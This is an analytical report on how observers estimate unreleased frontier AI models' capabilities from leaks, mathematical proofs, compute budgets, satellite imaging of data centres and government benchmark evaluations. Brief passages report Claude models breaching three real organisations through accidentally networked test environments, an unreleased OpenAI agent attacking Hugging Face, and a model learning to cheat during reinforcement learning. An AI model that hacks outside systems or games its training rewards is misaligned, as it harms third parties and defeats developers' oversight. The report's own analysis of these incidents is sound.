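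If the research model was about as large as Sol and clearly more capable, the improvement came mostly from something other than size, such as better training. An outsider who judged the models by size alone would have rated them about equal.

### Incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. In each, an outside evaluator's test environment had been unintentionally connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that the tests went back to April. The public therefore did not learn of the earliest breach for about three months or more.

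These incidents are weaker evidence of an internal lead than the attack on Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 was a public model, and with its safeguards removed it did broadly the same thing as the internal one. The models also did not have to break out, because the connection was already open. A foreign observer could conclude little more than that Anthropic had another unreleased model capable of attacking a real organisation.

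Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact. It might not have found the breaches without OpenAI's example. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed elsewhere, and a strong model that never attacks anyone leaves no trace of this kind. Known incidents therefore overrepresent models that developers test for hacking and contain badly.

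Anthropic's account of its repairs includes details of its internal work that it had no need to publish earlier. In February, the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to cheat, so this training was still under way in the month when staff received the first version. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and similar work and paused most new product features. Anthropic did not explain this until four months later, so an outsider who noticed fewer new features in Claude that spring could have thought the company's progress was slowing, when it was already using its strongest model.

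### Where people are less free to talk

All these stories depended on people who could publish what they knew. Outside researchers examined Anthropic's files for a reporter, and the company answered her questions the same day. Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew who was responsible. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to talk, though her report does not name the employees, even in the United States, where the law protects the press. In China, the state supervises the media and an employee who talks to a foreign reporter risks far more, so a comparable article would be much less likely to appear.

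Such restrictions would limit staff accounts most. A careless website setting can expose files in any country, and a foreign intelligence service can copy them even if no newspaper reports the leak. Some details of attacks on foreign victims would also come out, because the victims can report them. But Hugging Face learned only that some AI agent had attacked it, and the public learned from OpenAI whose agent it was. If the developer had been unable or unwilling to speak, the attack might have gone unexplained, and nobody abroad would have known that it involved an unreleased model.

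How much an analyst can infer from silence therefore depends on the country. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50 per cent probability that a country's developers have a model well ahead of their products, and ignores false reports. If such a model would become known within a few months 80 per cent of the time, and nothing comes out in that time, the probability that it exists falls to 0.1 / 0.6, or 17 per cent. If it would become known only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to just 0.45 / 0.95, or 47 per cent.

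Planted stories are also harder to catch where few people can speak openly. Outsiders could believe the Mythos leak because the company confirmed it, independent researchers had seen the files, and a system card followed. Where the state can influence both the newspaper and the company, the company's confirmation adds little evidence, and a foreign analyst may not know whether the story was true until a product is released.

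## What published results of unreleased models prove

Anyone with enough training can check a mathematical proof without relying on the company that published it, including mathematicians who work for a rival state. Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have published a series of results, mostly in mathematics, that they or their staff credit to models unavailable outside the companies. A correct proof of something new is the strongest public evidence that a developer had a particular ability by a particular date. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds, what the work cost and how much people helped.

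### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025 OpenAI tested an experimental model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model solved five of the six under contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or code. Three former medallists independently graded its written proofs and gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI organised the test itself, so the score is unofficial. The result still surprised forecasters, as prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at under 20 per cent, though on slightly stricter criteria.

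A claim that a model has solved an open problem has to be checked for novelty as well as correctness, unlike a claim about an olympiad problem, whose answer is already known. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of these problems had missed.

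The 2026 claims have held up better. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* notes that an unreleased model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture in May, and credits an internal version of Astra with solving or substantially advancing ten more long-standing problems. OpenAI had published those ten results by 1 August, so Astra existed at least 33 days before its first customers got it, six days more than the date of OpenAI's risk assessment implies.

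The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It credited an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The proof was complete on 5 September, two days after the first customers got Astra, so OpenAI was already using a stronger model when it released its flagship. Training of the new model had begun only on 28 August, so a risk report with a month-old cut-off could not have covered it by the time OpenAI announced the proof.

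On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, in 372 families of related results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude, a description that fits any of the internal models METR had named. OpenAI's model was still unreleased on 29 November, 85 days after it finished the Navier–Stokes proof.

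### What others have checked

Mathematicians check many of these proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes a proof as code. A small program called the kernel then tests every step against the rules of logic. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

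Logically sound code can still prove the wrong theorem. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers guarded against this. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled his 17 million lines, and several independent checkers accepted the result. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original contained malicious code. On 21 November, a day after publication, they declared full confidence in the proof.

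Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Eisenstadt and Metz that he had also verified the proof on his own computer (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*). A foreign government could do the same without having to trust anyone in the United States.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules also require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that nobody yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians care a great deal about understanding it, but a foreign observer can already tell whether the ability existed.

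The Navier–Stokes proof has a Lean version too. On 20 November mathematicians thought it appeared correct but had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. That same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced their own stronger solution.

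The 722 manuscripts vary more in quality. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, which may be serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

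If each family has one main result, 42 per cent comes to about 156 theorems. Even if every unchecked manuscript turned out to be wrong, the model would still have produced about 150 correct proofs, though not all of them answer questions mathematicians were asking.

### Who or what did the work

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not who found it. In principle, a company could credit a model with a proof that people had found. A human proof of the Riemann hypothesis may exist. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft is now 900 pages long.

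Alpöge's code is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written, so it is implausible that people alone wrote it. But its length is poor evidence of which model did the work. OpenAI's unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra, which customers were then starting to get, translated it into Lean in 17 hours. According to Epoch AI, the original proof of the Erdős conjecture took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines. The hard idea may fit in those 18 pages, which contain nothing that identifies the author.

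People steered the work behind the two most famous results. OpenAI's staff gave groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and encouraged them to try varied approaches. They then used Codex, the company's programming tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. When the agents unexpectedly solved a related problem, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the Riemann work towards the right setting and Claude then supplied the decisive step. A less expert user might not have got a result from the same model.

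Most of the October manuscripts needed less help. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American. This may matter more to a foreign government than the Riemann proof, though no single manuscript is as famous, because an ability that doesn't need an expert to operate it is easier to use at scale.

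Epoch AI has found it hard to separate human work from machine work. In its benchmark of open problems, it used to credit AI only with fully autonomous solutions and count all others as human work. It changed this rule in September 2026, after several cases in which people actively directed an AI to a solution.

OpenAI also had a hint, since it began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on versions of the problem with an outside force only after learning of the pair's work. The company denies having seen that work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even a rumour heard innocently is useful, because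 knowing that a problem has a solution justifies putting far more effort into finding it.

### The attempts that failed

A published success reveals little about reliability unless the developer also discloses how many problems it tried. If a model solves problems of a certain kind with probability *p* and the developer tries *N* of them, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 4,000 attempts. A developer that published only that success would look as capable as one whose model solved the first problem it was given. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI's August announcement left out the number of failures.

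In October OpenAI said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 372 families therefore imply a success rate of roughly one in ten. OpenAI did not publish the problems the model failed to solve, and Sutherland argues that it should. Without them, outsiders can't tell how hard the 4,000 were. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. Choosing its own questions would make the model look more reliable than it would on questions set by others.

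The known costs vary widely. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that OpenAI put the cost of the tokens (pieces of text) used to find the ten August solutions at about $2,000 in total. Willison took the figure to apply to each problem, but the results would be cheap either way. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the winning group, which produced some 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports a cost in the millions of dollars. A government should treat these as different capabilities, because a developer can afford to repeat a $2,000 result thousands of times but a multimillion-dollar one only occasionally.

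Even a published figure for computing power can mislead. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That average seems to cover only successes. If failed attempts used as much, the 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the figure measures computing power and does not mean a ChatGPT Pro customer could get the same proofs in three hours.

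OpenAI did not disclose the olympiad model's cost per problem or how the system differed from earlier ones. The company said only that the model used substantial computing power while working.

### What released models could do

An observer who wants to estimate an internal lead from such results has to know what the best released model could have done with the same problems. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems, called First Proof, and required that all the mathematical ideas come from the AI. According to The Sociable, systems including the released models GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently wrote proofs for all ten, but only two proofs survived expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on the same ten problems. OpenAI claimed six solutions, and mathematicians soon found possible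 holes in at least one.

If five of the six are right, and they include the two that the released models solved, the internal model's advantage rests on three problems. If two equally good systems differed on three problems, the internal model would be the one to solve all three one time in eight. OpenAI's staff also spent a week on the attempt, working with experts in the relevant fields. First Proof is therefore suggestive evidence of an internal lead in early 2026, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that lead.

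The Navier–Stokes dispute offers an accidental comparison between released and unreleased models. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mostly using the released GPT-5.6 Sol, before their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down under an outside force. About 100 of OpenAI's agents settled the version without a force in around 50 hours. OpenAI was much faster, but the two problems are not identical, OpenAI started with a rumour, and the pair did much of their work with older models. Experts using released tools had come close to OpenAI's result three weeks before the unreleased model reached it.

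A released model can also solve open problems. Meta says its Muse Spark, used through the ordinary chat window, helped mathematicians write six papers that settle five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Meta announced this days before OpenAI's October release. So one solved problem is no evidence that a company has a better unreleased model. Hundreds of solutions from single prompts are much better evidence, because no released model is known to have produced results at that rate.

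An observer could later measure the gap between the internal model and a released one by giving the released model the published problems. The released model would have to predate the solutions and have no internet access, or it might already know the solutions or look them up. The test would still exaggerate the internal model's lead unless OpenAI also published its failures, because the sample includes only problems that the internal model solved and omits any that only the released model could solve.

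A later release does not show for certain what the unreleased model could do, because the released version can be weaker. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found that the released version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier.

### From mathematics to other abilities

Mathematics suits AI training because computers can often check the answers. This fits METR's finding that internal agents did best on software tasks where progress was easy to check. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also notes that improving AI models involves a good deal of mathematical optimisation, so the skill might carry over to AI research, the use that would most concern a rival state.

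The proofs don't show which of these possibilities is true. A defence ministry could reasonably conclude from the Riemann result that Anthropic has a model of exceptional mathematical ability, which matters in fields such as cryptography. It would need other evidence to draw conclusions about weapons design or military planning, which have no equivalent of Lean for checking results.

### Why silence carries little information

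American companies have strong reasons to publish results like these. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after completing it, while a rival was close to publishing. Anthropic needed investors and customers to believe in its models. A state that wanted to hide its capability would have the opposite incentive. It could easily hide a proof by having the mathematicians involved not publish it, and it could keep using the model.

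Even in the United States, ordinary commercial reasons can delay a result. Alpöge told Anthropic's chief executive about his proof on the Sunday before he published it, and he suggests that he waited to publish until after the company's share launch on the Thursday, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Laboratories could also stop publishing results out of courtesy. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, the independent panel that OpenAI consulted before its October release, has asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use. If they complied, they would have no such results to publish, but their models would be as strong as before.

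As with leaks, the absence of a published result is stronger evidence when the result would probably have come out if it existed. A company about to sell shares would probably publish such a proof, so its silence is some evidence that it has none. A laboratory under orders to keep quiet would publish nothing whether or not it had one. A secretive state can also publish only what its released models could already do, and an analyst would then learn nothing about its unreleased ones.

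## What data centres, chips and spending show

A state that forbids its scientists to publish still needs chips, electricity and money to train a large model, and these leave traces. An observer can use them as an accountant would: estimate all the computing power that a developer or country has, subtract what it uses to serve customers and to train the models it has announced, and examine the remainder. If nothing ordinary could account for the remainder, an unannounced model might. As a formula:

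*R* = *C* − *S* − *T*

*C* is the total, *S* is the computing used to answer customers' requests, and *T* is the computing used for the final training runs of known models. A final training run produces the version a company releases. The smaller trial runs before it are counted in *R*.

### OpenAI's budget for 2024

The method needs a developer whose total spending is public, and OpenAI in 2024 is the best-known case. Epoch AI took the figures from press reports about documents that investors saw in September of that year. OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models). It also booked $1 billion for research computing, which it spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumes two years and so counts $2 billion for 2024, which brings the total to $6.8 billion. Because OpenAI rented nearly all its computing from cloud companies,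 this total covers almost all the computing it had.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025, a period chosen to allow for the months between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whose speed is a common unit of computing power, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using values near the middle of those ranges, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that all of OpenAI's final runs together cost $480 million, or 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion for training and research.

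OpenAI therefore spent about $4.5 billion (6.8 − 1.8 − 0.48), or two-thirds of its computing budget, on work other than serving customers and the final training runs of released models. That amount would have paid for about thirteen training runs the size of GPT-4.5's.

GPT-4.5 provides a test of the method. Epoch thinks its training ran from about May to September 2024, and OpenAI released it early in 2025. An analyst who did the subtraction in December 2024 would have had an unannounced model in the remainder, and would have got roughly $4.9 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The larger figure would not have revealed the model. The analyst would also have had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs, and assuming three years instead of two adds $1 billion to the remainder, more than twice what GPT-4.5 adds. The investor documents also contained only a projection for the last quarter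 of 2024, though Epoch notes that OpenAI's revenue and reported losses roughly fit the totals.

Some important models would be even harder to detect from spending. OpenAI built o1 and related models by training existing models further, and Epoch assumes that this took 1 to 30 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, presumably GPT-4o or its smaller version. Suppose GPT-4o took 3 × 10^25 operations, which is within Epoch's range. A chip running at a quarter of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second would need 33 million hours, which would cost $67 million at $2 an hour. The further training would then cost between $0.7 million and $20 million, less than half a per cent of the remainder. OpenAI may have had o1 internally for up to ten months before releasing it.

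### Why a large remainder is normal

One company in one year might be unusual, so Denain and Wu looked for other examples. MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI), two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final training runs cost.

| Company | Period | Research and training computing | Share used by final runs of released models | Remainder |
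|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $189 million |

The error margins are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 24. Z.ai's total covers only the fees it paid to outside computing providers and excludes its own equipment.

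Even so, released models account for less than a quarter of the spending at all three companies, so a large remainder is very weak evidence of a secret model. Suppose a company spends 100 units on research and training, including 12 on the final runs of released models. If it adds a secret run costing another 12, the released models' share falls from 12 per cent to 12/112, or 10.7 per cent. This drop is much smaller than the difference between MiniMax's and Z.ai's shares, and smaller than the uncertainty about MiniMax's share alone.

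Denain and Wu list other uses of the remainder: experiments at various scales, tests of ideas before a final run, the production of synthetic data (training material that models generate) and the training of models that are never released. An observer of secret models cares mainly about the last of these, but all of them use the same chips, electricity and money. A failed run costs as much per day as a successful one until engineers stop it. From outside, a released model that writes code for the company's own staff looks the same as a better, unreleased model doing that job. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs wait or crash, so part of the remainder paid for no computation.

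A company's accounts don't fully show how it uses its computing capacity. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch adds the two together. Microsoft also licenses OpenAI's models for its own products, and the cost of running them presumably isn't included in OpenAI's $1.8 billion inference bill. If an analyst measured the capacity of Microsoft's data centres and subtracted only OpenAI's inference, part of the remainder would be capacity that Microsoft uses to serve its own customers.

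An internal model may also use little computing relative to its importance. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of future AI progress, predicts that a leading company in 2027 will devote 35 per cent of its computing to experiments, 20 per cent to synthetic data, and only 5 to 10 per cent to running the AI systems that automate its research. If this is roughly right, the use that would matter most to a rival state would take one of the smaller shares of the company's computing.

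Spending figures are more useful for ruling out large training runs. Z.ai's entire disclosed budget, $216 million over a year, is less than the roughly $350 million that GPT-4.5's final run cost. Even the low end of Epoch's ranges for GPT-4.5 comes to about $130 million, or 60 per cent of Z.ai's budget. Z.ai therefore probably did not train a secret model on that scale between mid-2024 and mid-2025, unless it used its own equipment or somebody else paid. The budget limits the size of the run but is weaker evidence of the model's quality, because a company that learns from its rivals' work can skip many of the experiments they paid for.

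Share listings should make more such figures available. Denain and Wu hoped for data from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, and Anthropic has since gone public. But a prospectus covers past periods, and Z.ai's figures were about six months old when it listed. That is long enough for a company to train a model, use it internally and release it.

### Estimating capacity from above

Where a developer publishes no accounts, an observer can estimate *C* from its buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts do this for a public database of AI data centres. They find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images of freshly cleared land, and recognise it by its cooling units, its rows of backup generators and its substation. Then they count the cooling equipment. Chips turn the electricity they draw into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much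 power they can use:

power for computing = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) / overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is the result divided by the power that each chip and its share of the server need.

At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow in a permit document implied almost the same figure. *Google Omaha*, an Epoch AI entry updated in September 2026, puts the site's computing equipment at 237 megawatts and its chips at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s.

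Epoch expects its power estimate for any one site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 per cent of the time. Even if the conversion from power to chips were exact, that margin would put Omaha anywhere from 142,000 to 279,000 H100-equivalents. That gap is larger than the biggest cluster that Epoch thinks might have trained GPT-4.5.

Combining sources narrows the range of an estimate. Epoch had six sources of evidence for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, and they gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. An estimate based on one type of evidence can be badly wrong. Epoch first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans on the outside.

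Satellite images show when a data centre's roofs go on and its cooling units arrive, and thermal pictures from drones can help to show when the site starts operating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a private model that also uses satellite images. An intelligence service has better cameras than either organisation. None of these images show what the chips are doing, because a cluster that trains a secret model looks from above like one that answers customers' questions. An observer can therefore conclude that a developer could have trained a large model by a certain date, but not that it did.

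Observers often cannot tell which developer is using a data centre's computing capacity. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative" and says that deals between cloud companies and the AI developers who rent from them are often secret. It also reports that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so ownership of a site does not reliably show whose models run there.

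The subtraction is even harder for a whole country. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, when the total equalled about 20 million H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be half a per cent of that. Epoch's database covered only about 46 per cent of global capacity on 3 December 2026, and the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Budgets are also growing quickly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, so another training run as expensive as GPT-4.5's would use 0.7 per cent of that.

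### How well a state could hide a site

Studies of secret AI projects cover whether a state could hide an entire cluster, usually to help enforce treaties. Their results apply to unannounced models only if the state keeps the model at a secret site. A company that trains a secret model in a well-known data centre doesn't need to hide a building, and nothing suggests that Anthropic needed to hide one for Model 2.

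According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the chance of finding a hidden site depends mostly on its size. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. The detection threshold of 10,000 is based on one public experiment, in which a classifier written by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every site above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all the smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

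The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult. Purchase records give a rough upper limit on the number of chips a state could hide. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is still ten times the largest cluster in Epoch's range for GPT-4.5.

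Electricity use is limited evidence of a large AI cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, which a utility would probably notice. But other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, also draw large and steady amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and individual mines of up to 500 megawatts. A state could also bypass the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce enough electricity for such a cluster.

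A data centre under the sea would have no visible cooling towers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large one might escape detection completely once it was running, but that satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably detect its construction. An observer who started looking after that would have missed the best chance to find it. Construction could also reveal a hidden site on land, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden sites in the records of the companies that supply those parts.

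The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most optimistic estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the project's text, reports that the group thinks investigators could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips if the United States and China cooperated under a joint regime with access to chip companies' customer records. Missing 1.5 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents would leave 300,000 hidden. A government working alone, without the other side's records, would presumably miss more.

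These estimates concern how much computing could stay hidden, not the chance of catching a particular project. For a project of a given size, that chance also depends on how many people know about it. Larger sites employ more people and leave more records, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, unintentional leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to find them.

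### Rented, smuggled and scattered computing

A developer can also train a model in a country where nobody thinks to look for it. Epoch AI estimates how many chips smugglers have physically moved into China, mainly from indictments and press reports. Its estimate leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese customers use over the internet, which American export rules generally permit. An analyst using satellite images would find such a data centre and attribute it to its owner or host country. The subtraction would then use too little capacity for China and too much for the other country. However, the owner knows which customers it bills, so if it is an American cloud company, the US government could find out who uses the data centre.

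Smuggling has the same effect on purchase records. The manufacturer records a sale to a buyer in a third country, but the chips are running in China. Because its evidence comes largely from cases that prosecutors or journalists uncovered, Epoch has to estimate how many shipments went undetected.

Scattering chips over many sites makes each site harder to notice. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a company that sells intelligence on China, counts more than 250 AI data centres in the network China is building. A large number of data centres is not in itself a sign of concealment. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that developers are getting better at training one model across several smaller clusters. In that case, no single building would be large enough to stand out. However, a widely scattered project would involve more people who could reveal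 it.

### Which traces work better for which country

Satellites cover both the United States and China, but permits make American sites much easier to interpret. Many American local governments put building and air-quality permits online, often with blueprints and the number and capacity of the backup generators. Other countries publish permits less consistently, and Epoch AI's database still consists mostly of American sites. Analysts also look for substations, but in China these are often hidden inside buildings. Outsiders can still study particular Chinese sites in detail, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger data centre.

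Chip records are also less detailed for China. The 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a company include 1.12 million that it could assign only to China as a whole. An American analyst can use that figure to help estimate a national total, but not to work out whether Alibaba or a military institute has the chips. However, China's smaller stock of chips makes the ceiling more useful. The 1.12 million chips come to about half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so a secret project that had all of them would still have less computing power than OpenAI, unless it also used smuggled chips that Epoch had missed or capacity rented abroad.

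Company accounts are sometimes easier to obtain for Chinese developers than for American ones. MiniMax and Z.ai published their research computing costs in official filings, while the figures for OpenAI came from investor documents seen by journalists. But Chinese developers that are unlisted or part of a larger group don't have to publish comparable figures, and neither do state laboratories.

Secret government spending is more likely to come out in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (May 2026) described a secret $9 billion request for AI chips, citing current and former officials. A Chinese reader could learn from it roughly how much computing American intelligence agencies wanted to buy. But the chips were meant to let the agencies make full use of the latest AI models, so even this unusually specific leak did not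 show whether the agencies had a model of their own.

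## What the United States and China can see of each other's models

American evaluators can download most of China's leading models, run them on their own computers and test them for as long as they like. Chinese evaluators can't do this with the leading American models, which are neither open-weight nor on sale in China. But American developers publish far more about their unreleased models than Chinese developers do, so China can read a good deal about those models, while the United States knows little about China's.

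### How far apart the released models are

CAISI, the American government's testing institute, evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro in April and found that it trailed the best American models by about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them it borrowed item response theory, a method from the study of school examinations. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

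*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every 200 points of ability roughly triple its odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model closest in ability to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

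DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Most of the difference from CAISI's results comes from the choice of tests. On one set of school olympiad problems, where strong models nearly all score above 90 per cent, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97 to 92. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it lost 44 to 60. Developers can't train on an unpublished test, and CAISI says it chose its tests before it saw the results. But Chinese readers can't rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI for that part of the eight-month gap.

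The next Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did better. Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of about six months. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of about four months. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, which would have meant a gap of at most two months.

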